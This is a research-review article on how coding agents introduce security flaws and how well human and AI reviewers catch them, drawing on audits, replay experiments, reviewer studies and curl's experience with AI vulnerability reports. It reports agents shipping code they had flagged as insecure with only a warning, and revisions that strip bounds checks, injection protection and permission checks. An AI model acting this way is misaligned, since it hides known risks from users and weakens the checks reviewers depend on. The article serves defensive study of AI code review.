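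Deng and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean code that relies on something the model made up. Most invented functions crash the program and get fixed, which helps explain why hallucination accounts for only 1.1% of the flaws. The cases that remain cause no visible error. In one application, the agent called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The surrounding code caught the error and carried on, so the application stored its secrets without effective encryption. A reviewer needs to check whether the function exists and what the program does when the call fails. Looking at the stored data is a quick way to find out.

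In nine cases, all of them serious, the agent followed insecure instructions. One project's instruction file told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a few places along in the alphabet. There were probably more such cases, because the researchers could count only those in which the instruction was still in the project. Here the reviewer has to ask whether the requirement itself is safe. They need to see the prompts to do that, so Aitel and Geer's proposal to record prompts would help.

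### Replaying 70 of the mistakes

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a different model or prompt would have prevented the mistakes. They picked 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except hallucination, and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. Then they asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt with GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, and the other seven set-ups each changed one thing.

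| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Strongest model | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weakest model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

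Overall, the flaw returned in 434 runs, or 25.8%. This rate doesn't apply to everyday coding, because every task had already produced a flaw once. The researchers checked only whether the original flaw returned, so a run that avoided it could still have added a different one.

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate at which the flaw returned by 14.8 percentage points, even though the prompt didn't name the flaw. It worked especially well on hidden security rules, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. The extra security instructions were almost as effective overall but made no difference to forgotten obligations. In those cases the flaw returned in 6 of 21 runs with or without the instructions, so a reviewer still has to search for unfinished work.

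Detailed technical prompts raised the rate by 20 points. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that the agents followed the technical details literally and made fewer security decisions of their own. The result must depend partly on which details the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that vague prompts are safer in general. They advise users only against supplying technical details they don't fully understand.

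The strongest model did no better than the middle one, with one more failure in 210 runs. Three identical runs of each combination of flaw and set-up gave different results in 22% of cases, so one secure result doesn't show that the same agent and prompt will produce another.

In 90 of the 434 failures, the agent had named the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. A reviewer can therefore find some flaws by reading the agent's comments and closing messages.

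Agents can identify many more of their flaws when asked. When Sun and colleagues had agents review their own vulnerable C and C++ solutions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In the replay experiment, though, asking the agent to review its changes prevented only four failures in 210 runs. The experiments used different tasks and some different models, but the timing of the request may also matter. Sun and colleagues asked in a follow-up question after the code was finished, while Deng and colleagues included the request in the original prompt. The 69.9% covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code.

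### Asking for secure code

The production-ready prompt did not state the security requirements. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of stating them. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, build each one twice. The two versions of the prompt were identical except that one ended with a fixed paragraph of security requirements, such as protecting database queries and letting users act only on their own data.

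Automatic scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application with the paragraph, and the effect was similar for both agents. In the applications' own code, high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed these findings, and most of the overall reduction came from fewer problems with simple settings, such as missing security headers and weak cookie options. The 35% therefore can't be compared with the results of the replay experiment, where people judged whether a specific flaw had returned.

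Applications built with the paragraph also relied on about twice as many outside packages, and high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per package did not rise, so the agents were choosing more packages rather than worse ones. Some of the packages were unnecessary. For applications with no user accounts, 36 of 38 builds with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of 38 without it. The agents had apparently treated some of the security requirements as features to build.

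Much of the extra risk came from a few packages. Among the Node.js applications built with the paragraph, Andročec found 67 that used at least one of three particular packages for passwords or data storage, and all 67 had high-severity warnings. Another 12 used only alternatives to those packages, and none had high-severity warnings. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives the reviewer good reason to read the list of packages as well as the code.

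Andročec's detailed paragraph helped, while the detailed prompts in the replay experiment did harm. This is probably because his paragraph prescribed specific protections, down to the methods for scrambling passwords, while the replay prompts gave technical instructions for the feature without indicating which protection was at stake.

Even naming the exact flaw in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent it. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for secure production code and told them which weaknesses to avoid. A scanner still found a flaw in 23% of the results. The researchers had selected prompts that tended to produce flaws, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. More worrying for a reviewer, 12.7% of the results had a flaw but passed their functional tests.

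Security instructions may help less when an agent changes an existing program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* covers 186 real tasks in which human developers had once made a security mistake. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, produced working solutions for 57% of them but secure ones for only 11.8%, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. Andročec suggests that a security paragraph works best in a new application, where the agent is still choosing the basic settings. An existing program already has those settings, and the mistakes that remain are in the logic.

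### Ten rounds of improvement

Agents rarely write code just once. Users ask for new features, more speed or a tidier structure, and each request may change code that was already secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java samples that tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to revise each sample ten times in a row, with no human review between revisions. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The researchers don't specify the baseline for this increase, but it must be one of the revision rounds, probably the first, because the starting code had no vulnerabilities.

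The number of vulnerabilities depended heavily on the request. Requests for new features led to 158 and requests for speed to 124, compared with 67 for vague requests to improve the code and 38 for requests to make it more secure. In one example, GPT-4o made a memory function faster in the first round by removing its bounds check. In another, it responded to a vague request to improve some database code by removing the protection against injection in the second round.

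GPT-4o is an old model, and later results are more mixed. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found that 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains had more flaws after ten rounds than at the start. The figure was between 4.2% and 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. However, the researchers counted flaws of every severity for GPT-4o and only critical and high-severity ones for the other three models, so the lower figures don't necessarily show progress.

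Revision can also improve security overall. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied files that set up cloud services. A scanner reported problems, and a model tried to fix them in up to five rounds. The share of security checks that the files passed rose from 73% to about 83%. In 13.8% of cases, a check that had passed later failed for at least one part of the set-up. In 3.3%, a check went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. The models in this study had a list of specific problems to fix, whereas Shukla and colleagues often asked for something that competes with security. Both teams recommend a limit of about three rounds. Shukla and colleagues do so because a person should review the code by then, and Agyekum and Santos because further rounds brought little benefit.

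Running a scanner between rounds of revision does not replace a human reviewer. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting every revision that caused new scanner warnings, and no chain of revisions got worse by the scanner's count. But when another AI model reviewed the results, it found new security weaknesses in 20.8% of the chains, compared with 12.5% when no scanner was used. The reviewing model may have made mistakes, but the individual cases are easy to understand. A model deleted the function that checked users' input when asked to simplify some code, and created a route around the permission check when asked for an administrator shortcut. The scanner had no rule for either change.

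A reviewer who reads only the new lines would miss a deleted function. After several rounds of AI revision, the reviewer should compare the code with the last version a person approved and make sure every check in the old version has an equivalent in the new one.

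## How well do people catch flaws in code that an AI wrote?

Most research on human reviewers records how long they look at code, what they approve, or what they say they do, but little of it counts the flaws they find. The closest thing to a catch rate comes from a study of 14 engineers, two of whom noticed a security problem without being told about it.

### Fourteen engineers at work

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The engineers could add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The instructions never mentioned security, but each task gave a careful engineer reason to consider it. The new feature let users change their display name and biography, so the program had to check whose profile it was changing.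 The bug was in an upload function that saved everyone's files in the same temporary location, so one user's file could get mixed up with another's.

None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 didn't ask.) Twelve of the 14 then either didn't check the result for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

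One of the two engineers who caught something was reading the code for the profile feature when she saw that it took the user's identity from the request, which the sender can alter, instead of from the login session. This let anyone edit anyone else's profile, a flaw similar to the one in the earlier invoice example. The other engineer fixed the upload bug, then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent replied that someone could flood the service with requests until it stopped working, which he admitted he hadn't thought of.

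Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who builds the profile feature by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think about misuse while deciding. If an agent builds it, the programmer never makes that decision and considers the question only if they read the finished code with misuse in mind. By then the feature already works, and they may be in a hurry to move on.

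This fits what the engineers said about their work. But the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the same people would have thought of security if they had written the code themselves. The missing prompts matter either way because, as Andročec points out, the agent's default ships when nobody specifies the security requirement.

Bappy and colleagues also found that experience didn't predict who would catch a flaw. The two successful engineers had about two and three years in the profession, and some with four or five years missed problems. This evidence is thin, because two successes are too few to show a pattern. Nobody in the study had worked for more than five years, and a reviewer with fifteen years in security might do much better. The grouping is also odd, since two engineers with two years' experience appear among those who started before 2022.

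The engineers may also be better at catching flaws than they appeared in the sessions. One was satisfied with his result but said that at his real job "I wouldn't be". All of them were checking code they had just asked an AI to write, which is a different task from reviewing a colleague's pull request.

### What a label does to a reviewer's attention

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, and tracked their eye movements. In two of the files, a comment credited one or two passages to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. People had written all the code before October 2021. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not others, so the researchers could separate the effect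 of the label from the quality of the code.

The participants looked at labelled code for longer, but how much longer depended on the passage. The difference was negligible for very short code, about 5 seconds on top of the usual 15 for six lines with nested conditions, and largest for a complex 25-line passage, at about 15 seconds, or 60%.

People's eyes move in shorter jumps when they study a text closely than when they skim it. The reviewers' jumps were about the same length with and without the label, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

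That conclusion depends on an indirect measure. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes the same jumps both times but may well notice more the second time. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Their own experiment can't settle the matter because they didn't measure how many faults the participants found. They had planted faults in every file only to make the review realistic.

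In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same standards. The other 12 had looked for different things in the labelled passages. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and untidy style, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Their employers' rules were little help, since such rules tend to require extra care without specifying what to check.

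The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt. Some read it as background, and others compared the code with it line by line to check whether the AI had followed it. This comparison can catch instructions that the AI misunderstood, but it can't reveal a rule that the prompt left out. Unstated rules led to more than half of the flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

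Telling reviewers whether a person or an AI wrote code can affect their choices as well as their attention. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, with two possible repairs for each. AI models had written both repairs, and both passed the relevant tests. After participants made a choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, then let them choose again. Participants tended to switch to the repair with the human label, although most didn't mention authorship when they explained their final choice.

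The experiment measured preference, so it gives some idea of what people valued in a repair but doesn't show how often they picked the safer one. Participants rated each repair on five-point scales. A one-point advantage for keeping the program's existing functions intact multiplied the odds of choosing a repair by about 2.6, compared with 2.1 for removing the vulnerability. Even though the task was to repair a security flaw, people cared about as much whether the program would still work as whether the flaw was gone.

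*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments on labels disagree. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In a much larger one, 385 developers decided whether to accept changes that were sometimes wrong. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. The larger experiment comes closer to measuring mistakes than the eye-tracking study does, and it suggests that a team would gain more from keeping agents' changes simple than from labelling them.

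Labels may still be useful, because people are poor at recognising AI-written code without them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 participants could not do so reliably. When the researchers told participants that an AI had written the code, they checked it more and did better by some measures. The study used short pieces of code, however. A real pull request may mix an agent's code with a person's later corrections, and one label for the whole request doesn't show who wrote which parts.

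### Security changes in real projects

Records from real projects show what reviewers did outside a laboratory, but not what they noticed. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They identified 1,293 that were meant to improve security, for instance by fixing a vulnerability or adding a login system.

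Of the requests that had reached a decision, maintainers (the people who run a project) merged 61.5% of the security ones and 77.3% of the others into their code. The median security request took 3.9 hours to close, compared with under seven minutes for other requests. Security requests also drew more than twice as many comments. Siddiq and colleagues see this as a sign that people examine agents' security work more closely.

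Some of them probably do, but the overall figures exaggerate the difference, as the results for each agent show.

| Agent | Security requests merged | Other requests merged | Median hours to close, security | Median hours to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
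| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Codex submitted nearly two thirds of the requests but relatively few of the security ones, and projects usually accepted its work within minutes. It therefore raises the average for other requests far more than the average for security requests. For four of the five agents, the gap between security requests and other requests is less than six percentage points, and for two of those four, security requests did slightly better. Claude Code is the exception, but it submitted fewer than 70 security requests. The data are also lopsided because one project received 8,913 of the 33,596 requests.

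Size explains part of the gap too. Among requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged security changes about as often as others. Among those with longer descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the rest. (The length of a description is a rough guide to the size of a change, but it was the only measure available for every request.)

Maintainers of the same projects merged 79.2% of people's security pull requests, a higher share than of the agents', though people's requests took longer to close, with a median of 7.0 hours. The agents' lower merge rate could mean that reviewers caught more bad changes or that they turned down good ones out of distrust, and the rejection records don't distinguish between the two.

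These figures cover only changes that were openly about security. A missing permission check is more likely to appear in a request for an ordinary feature, where the title gives the reviewer no reason to suspect a flaw. Those requests typically closed within minutes.

### More reviews, fewer comments

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed changes in another collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

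How reassuring this is depends on who reviewed the code. For 40.1% of the agent-written requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written requests. Agents' code gets less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues consider either choice defensible. But the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study were in the same position as these developers, and most of them missed the flaws.

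*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved the request in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

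Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes stop looking closely at the next one. But the agents also improved during 2025, so approvals may have risen because the code was better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule this out. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change.

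The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at how regular reviewers behaved over time. A project can review more of its agents' changes and still read each one less closely. The studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when unreviewed changes were most common in the other study.

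### Over-trust

People tend to trust automated output too much. Bappy and colleagues note that this tendency grows when a tool performs well on average, because its occasional failures become harder to notice. Agents' code usually works, so after each success users have a little less reason to check the next result.

In the best-known experiment on over-trust in AI-written code, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University studied 47 participants. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than today's agents, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Participants also wrote their own programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have reviewed somebody else's.

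Later work partly supports this. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions from a chatbot, such as an outdated method of scrambling data, without checking them properly. Warnings and security guidelines reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

How much people say they trust these tools has changed. Most of the engineers Bappy and colleagues interviewed rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human-written one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would withhold approval from an AI-written request and 19.4% from a human-written one.

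The respondents also said that they consider a human author's record and knowledge of the project when deciding whether to approve a change, but that for an AI-written change they care more about the prompt writer's expertise and about keeping the change small. More than half (55.2%) said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They put less weight on test coverage, which is sensible because so much insecure code passes its functional tests.

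These answers come from a questionnaire that asked people to compare the two kinds of code side by side, which encourages them to report a difference. The engineers in the coding sessions voiced similar doubts, yet most of them accepted flawed code later in the same session. Whether people say they distrust the code is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will find the flaw. Distrust can even mislead people, as it did the participants who dropped their chosen repair because of a false label.

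### Who does the extra work

Careful review takes time, often from someone other than the person who saved time by using an agent. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they decide whether an AI-written request deserves their attention. Few treated AI authorship as reason enough to reject a request. The practitioners wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, and evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code once it was in use.

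When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. If someone submits the invoice page without saying who may see an invoice, the reviewer has to find out, and a busy reviewer may not try. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". Their evidence is again what people say they do, but they also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

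Newcomers may bear some of the burden. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite estimated that one-time contributors to open-source projects now have their work merged 18.18% less often than they would have without the influx of AI-written contributions. When researchers checked the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these policies allowed AI help, and about three quarters required a person to be involved.

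Agarwal and colleagues studied how a heavier workload affects review quality. They used a language model to sort through 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by practitioners, then built a causal theory from the results. Many practitioners said that agents produce more code than a team can read, so reviewers skim, get tired and eventually approve changes with barely a glance. Some added that polished code makes them less wary because it looks like a careful colleague wrote it.

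These are opinions, some from companies with tools to sell, and Agarwal and colleagues present them as hypotheses for others to test. Some of them fit the measurements. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the comments got shorter, which is consistent with a growing backlog. A backlog would also fit the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in firms that had adopted coding agents. Neither study counted the flaws that got through.

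### Learning to review

Programmers have traditionally learned to review by writing code and having more experienced colleagues criticise it. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection fear that agents will weaken both kinds of training. Juniors who write less code get less practice at the decisions they will later judge, and seniors who skim their code give them less feedback. Skimming also teaches the seniors little, so a team that reviews badly may get worse at it.

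Other practitioners report the opposite, that regularly reviewing AI-written pull requests has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. Both reports could be true of different people. Someone who can already recognise a missing permission check can practise on an agent's output, while a beginner may read the same code and see nothing wrong.

In Bappy and colleagues' sessions, none of the four engineers who had trained and worked entirely in the era of AI tools caught an unmentioned flaw, compared with two of the other ten. This is only a hint of a difference, because if just one of the four had caught one, their group would have had the higher success rate.

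The engineer who found the profile flaw had only about two years' experience, but she knew that a program mustn't let the sender of a request state their own identity. This suggests that people can learn some of the skill without first spending a decade writing software. Another participant said he kept his knowledge current through security blogs and capture-the-flag exercises, which are contests where people find and exploit planted flaws.

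Asking the agent what security concerns remain is an even easier habit to teach, but somebody still has to judge the answer. Bappy and colleagues worry that the people who depend most on AI tools may be the least able to do that.

Experiments on learning to program with AI help could test these fears if they measured how well learners review code. How quickly learners finish a task, or whether they can later write a similar function, is weak evidence of that skill. A better trial would train one group with AI help and another without it, then have both groups review unfamiliar programs containing known flaws. The researchers would count the flaws each person found and the false alarms they raised. Some of the flaws would need to be missing checks, since spotting a faulty line is a different and probably easier skill.

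## How much of the review can AI do?

AI tools can search far more code than people have time to read, and the better ones can also test whether a suspected flaw is real. In the audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, Deng and colleagues counted the reports remaining after every stage, which gives a good idea of how much work this leaves for people.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Deng and colleagues used two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, running models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent audited every application twice, with different security instructions each time. The 800 audits took about 128 hours of computing and produced an average of 56 reports per application.

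| Stage | Work by AI | Work by people | Reports left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Searched each application four times | Chose the agents and instructions | 11,150 |
| Merging | Helped match reports of the same flaw | Reviewed the reports and kept only flaws that an AI had introduced | 2,125 |
| Testing | Checked whether an outsider could exploit each flaw | Built the testing agent | 1,287 |
| Confirming | None | Judged every remaining case twice and rated its severity | 1,186 |

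In the testing stage, an agent traced the user's input through the code and looked for any check along the way. It then tried to construct a harmless request that would trigger the flaw on the live site. In the last stage, two of the researchers independently read the code and inspected the site. A flaw counted only if both thought someone could exploit it.

The audits produced about nine raw reports for every confirmed flaw, but most of the excess may be duplicates rather than false alarms, because a real flaw found by all four audits produces four reports. After duplicates were merged, 939 of the 2,125 candidates (44%) failed later checks. The testing agent rejected 838 of these, leaving only 101 for the two experts to reject. However, the experts never saw the candidates the agent rejected, so any real flaws among them are missing from the final count.

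The experts still had a lot to read, since two people judging 1,287 cases makes 2,574 judgements. If we assume 15 minutes per judgement for illustration, that would be about 640 hours, or five times as long as the computing took. This comes to a little over three hours for each of the 200 applications, which is still short for a security audit.

To find out what the method missed, Deng and colleagues ran it on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that OWASP provides for security training. The method found 95.7% of the known flaws. Juice Shop is a fairly easy test, because people have published solutions to many of its flaws and the models had probably learned from some of them. Other flaws in the test became public only after the models' training ended.

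Two outside security researchers also audited 20 of the projects without seeing the AI's reports, and every flaw they found was already in those reports. By a standard rule of thumb, though, finding no misses in only 20 projects is still compatible with misses in up to 15% of all projects. The comparison also leaves out any flaws that both the researchers and the AI overlooked.

### Models reviewing their own code

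Claude Code wrote many of these applications and was one of the agents that audited them. Deng and colleagues recognised that this could bias the results, which is one reason they used a second agent.

Blain and Noiseux tested how well models review their own code. They took 89 pieces of code in which their solver had proved a flaw and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. GPT-4o did worst, recognising 12 of its 18, while Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own.

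Telling these models in advance to follow security best practices had helped much less. In Blain and Noiseux's tests, it reduced the share of flawed outputs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. So the models could often recognise mistakes that they still made when writing code.

One likely reason is that a feature request requires only working code, while a request for a security review directs the model to the rare inputs that cause trouble. Blain and Noiseux suggest that training models to review code doesn't reliably improve how they write it, but their experiment didn't test this.

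The models also did much better than ordinary scanners. Six static analysis tools together flagged only 2 of the 90 proven flaws from the same set. (One of the 90 dropped out of the review test because of a technical fault.)

But every sample had a flaw, as in Sun and colleagues' test, so the result doesn't show how often the models raise false alarms. The models were also old by 2026. About three quarters of the flaws were in C code, and many were arithmetic faults that a reviewer can recognise without knowing what the program is for.

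### A second model as reviewer

Many teams have one model write code and another review it. How much the second model adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each of two models can find 80 of them. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 4 flaws. If they miss the same 20, the second review finds nothing new.

Models from different companies share some habits, so a second model from a different company isn't necessarily an independent reviewer. Blain and Noiseux found the same unguarded memory calculation in code from all seven models they tested. The models might still catch it in a review, since the self-review test shows that models can recognise flaws they tend to write.

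Scanners work differently from an AI reviewer, and adding their findings to its comments can help remove more problems. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks. A second model reviewed each program, and the original model then repaired it. On average, scanners reported 42% fewer problems after the repair. When the original model also received the scanners' findings, the reduction was 57%, and all four models did better than with the second model's comments alone.

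Part of that extra improvement comes from how Surikov measured it. The same scanners produced the findings and checked the repairs, so a model could score well by fixing only what those scanners can detect. One of them, CodeQL, had missed all 90 of Blain and Noiseux's proven flaws.

A different model, new instructions and an ordinary scanner are all worth adding to a review. But none of them supplies a rule that only the owner knows, so they can all miss violations of it, just as the AI that wrote the code can.

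### Review tools since 2025

Dedicated review tools were poor at finding security flaws not long ago. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested an early preview of GitHub's AI reviewer on code from seven collections with known vulnerabilities. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or style. On one training application, it reviewed 1,011 files and commented only on a typing error.

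A pull request with a thousand files is unusual, so the test was harder than everyday use. Some of the weakness also came from the product rather than the model. The reviewer skipped one settings file, but Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in it when the researchers asked. The test is now mainly of historical interest.

By 2026, AI reviewers had become useful even to curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that 573 people wrote its current code. Curl is therefore a test of AI as a reviewer, not of AI-written code.

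Stenberg's weekly report of 12 June 2026 lists four AI tools that the curl project itself uses, including Copilot and OpenAI's Codex Security. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) reports that the tools checking curl's pull requests regularly point out problems, which the programmers then fix. Some mistakes still get through, and Stenberg treats the tools as an addition to human review.

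An empty report from such a tool is weak evidence that the code is safe. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Codex Security reported nothing in curl and that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong security skills, could find no more flaws. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system, which produced 29 reports, and the company counts six new CVE entries from the search (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

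Fort was writing on AISLE's own website, but curl's records support the broader point. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person has found. He also credits the skilled people who backed up the AI's findings. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) explains that by October the project had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in its next release, including one serious enough to bring the release forward.

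### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

The evidence for AI's ability to exploit flaws is strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a clear improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

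Anthropic followed Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5, which is only modestly better. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's figures for one benchmark of full attacks, in which Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with as much spending. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and code.

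Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Mythos and rated it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

The results on curl were more modest. Someone with access to Mythos scanned the project's 178,000 lines and sent Stenberg five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while SecurityWeek reports that three were known issues already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. Several AI tools had already searched curl, so Mythos had less left to find there than in most programs.

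Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain for reviewers may be fewer false positives and better judgements of severity. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, much as the testing agent did in the audit of 200 applications.

### Reports arrive faster than fixes

Accurate reports also take time to deal with. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* (2026), the auditing firm SRLabs argues that AI has made code and vulnerability reports easy to produce, but the supply of experts who can check them hasn't grown at the same rate.

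curl has been through two versions of this problem. Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports sent to its reward programme turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that chatbots had made up, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Then the reports got better and more numerous. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March.

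Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, from May, that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Someone has to verify each claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, and prepare a public notice. Stenberg already worked 50 hours a week, plus more late at night, and was now spending nearly all his days on security reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

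Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). If each report took one working day, a full-time developer would have to work seven days a week to keep up with one report a day. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones, and some are duplicates because several people run the same tools. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

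In the summer of 2026, curl stopped accepting security reports for a month. The team feared a surge when it reopened in August, but it received only seven reports in the week covered by Stenberg's 8 August update, one of which was a new vulnerability. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg doesn't want to turn the reports away, because he argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

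Stenberg now finds most AI-assisted reports accurate, but other projects may not. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI submissions were still a problem, especially for large projects. Their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

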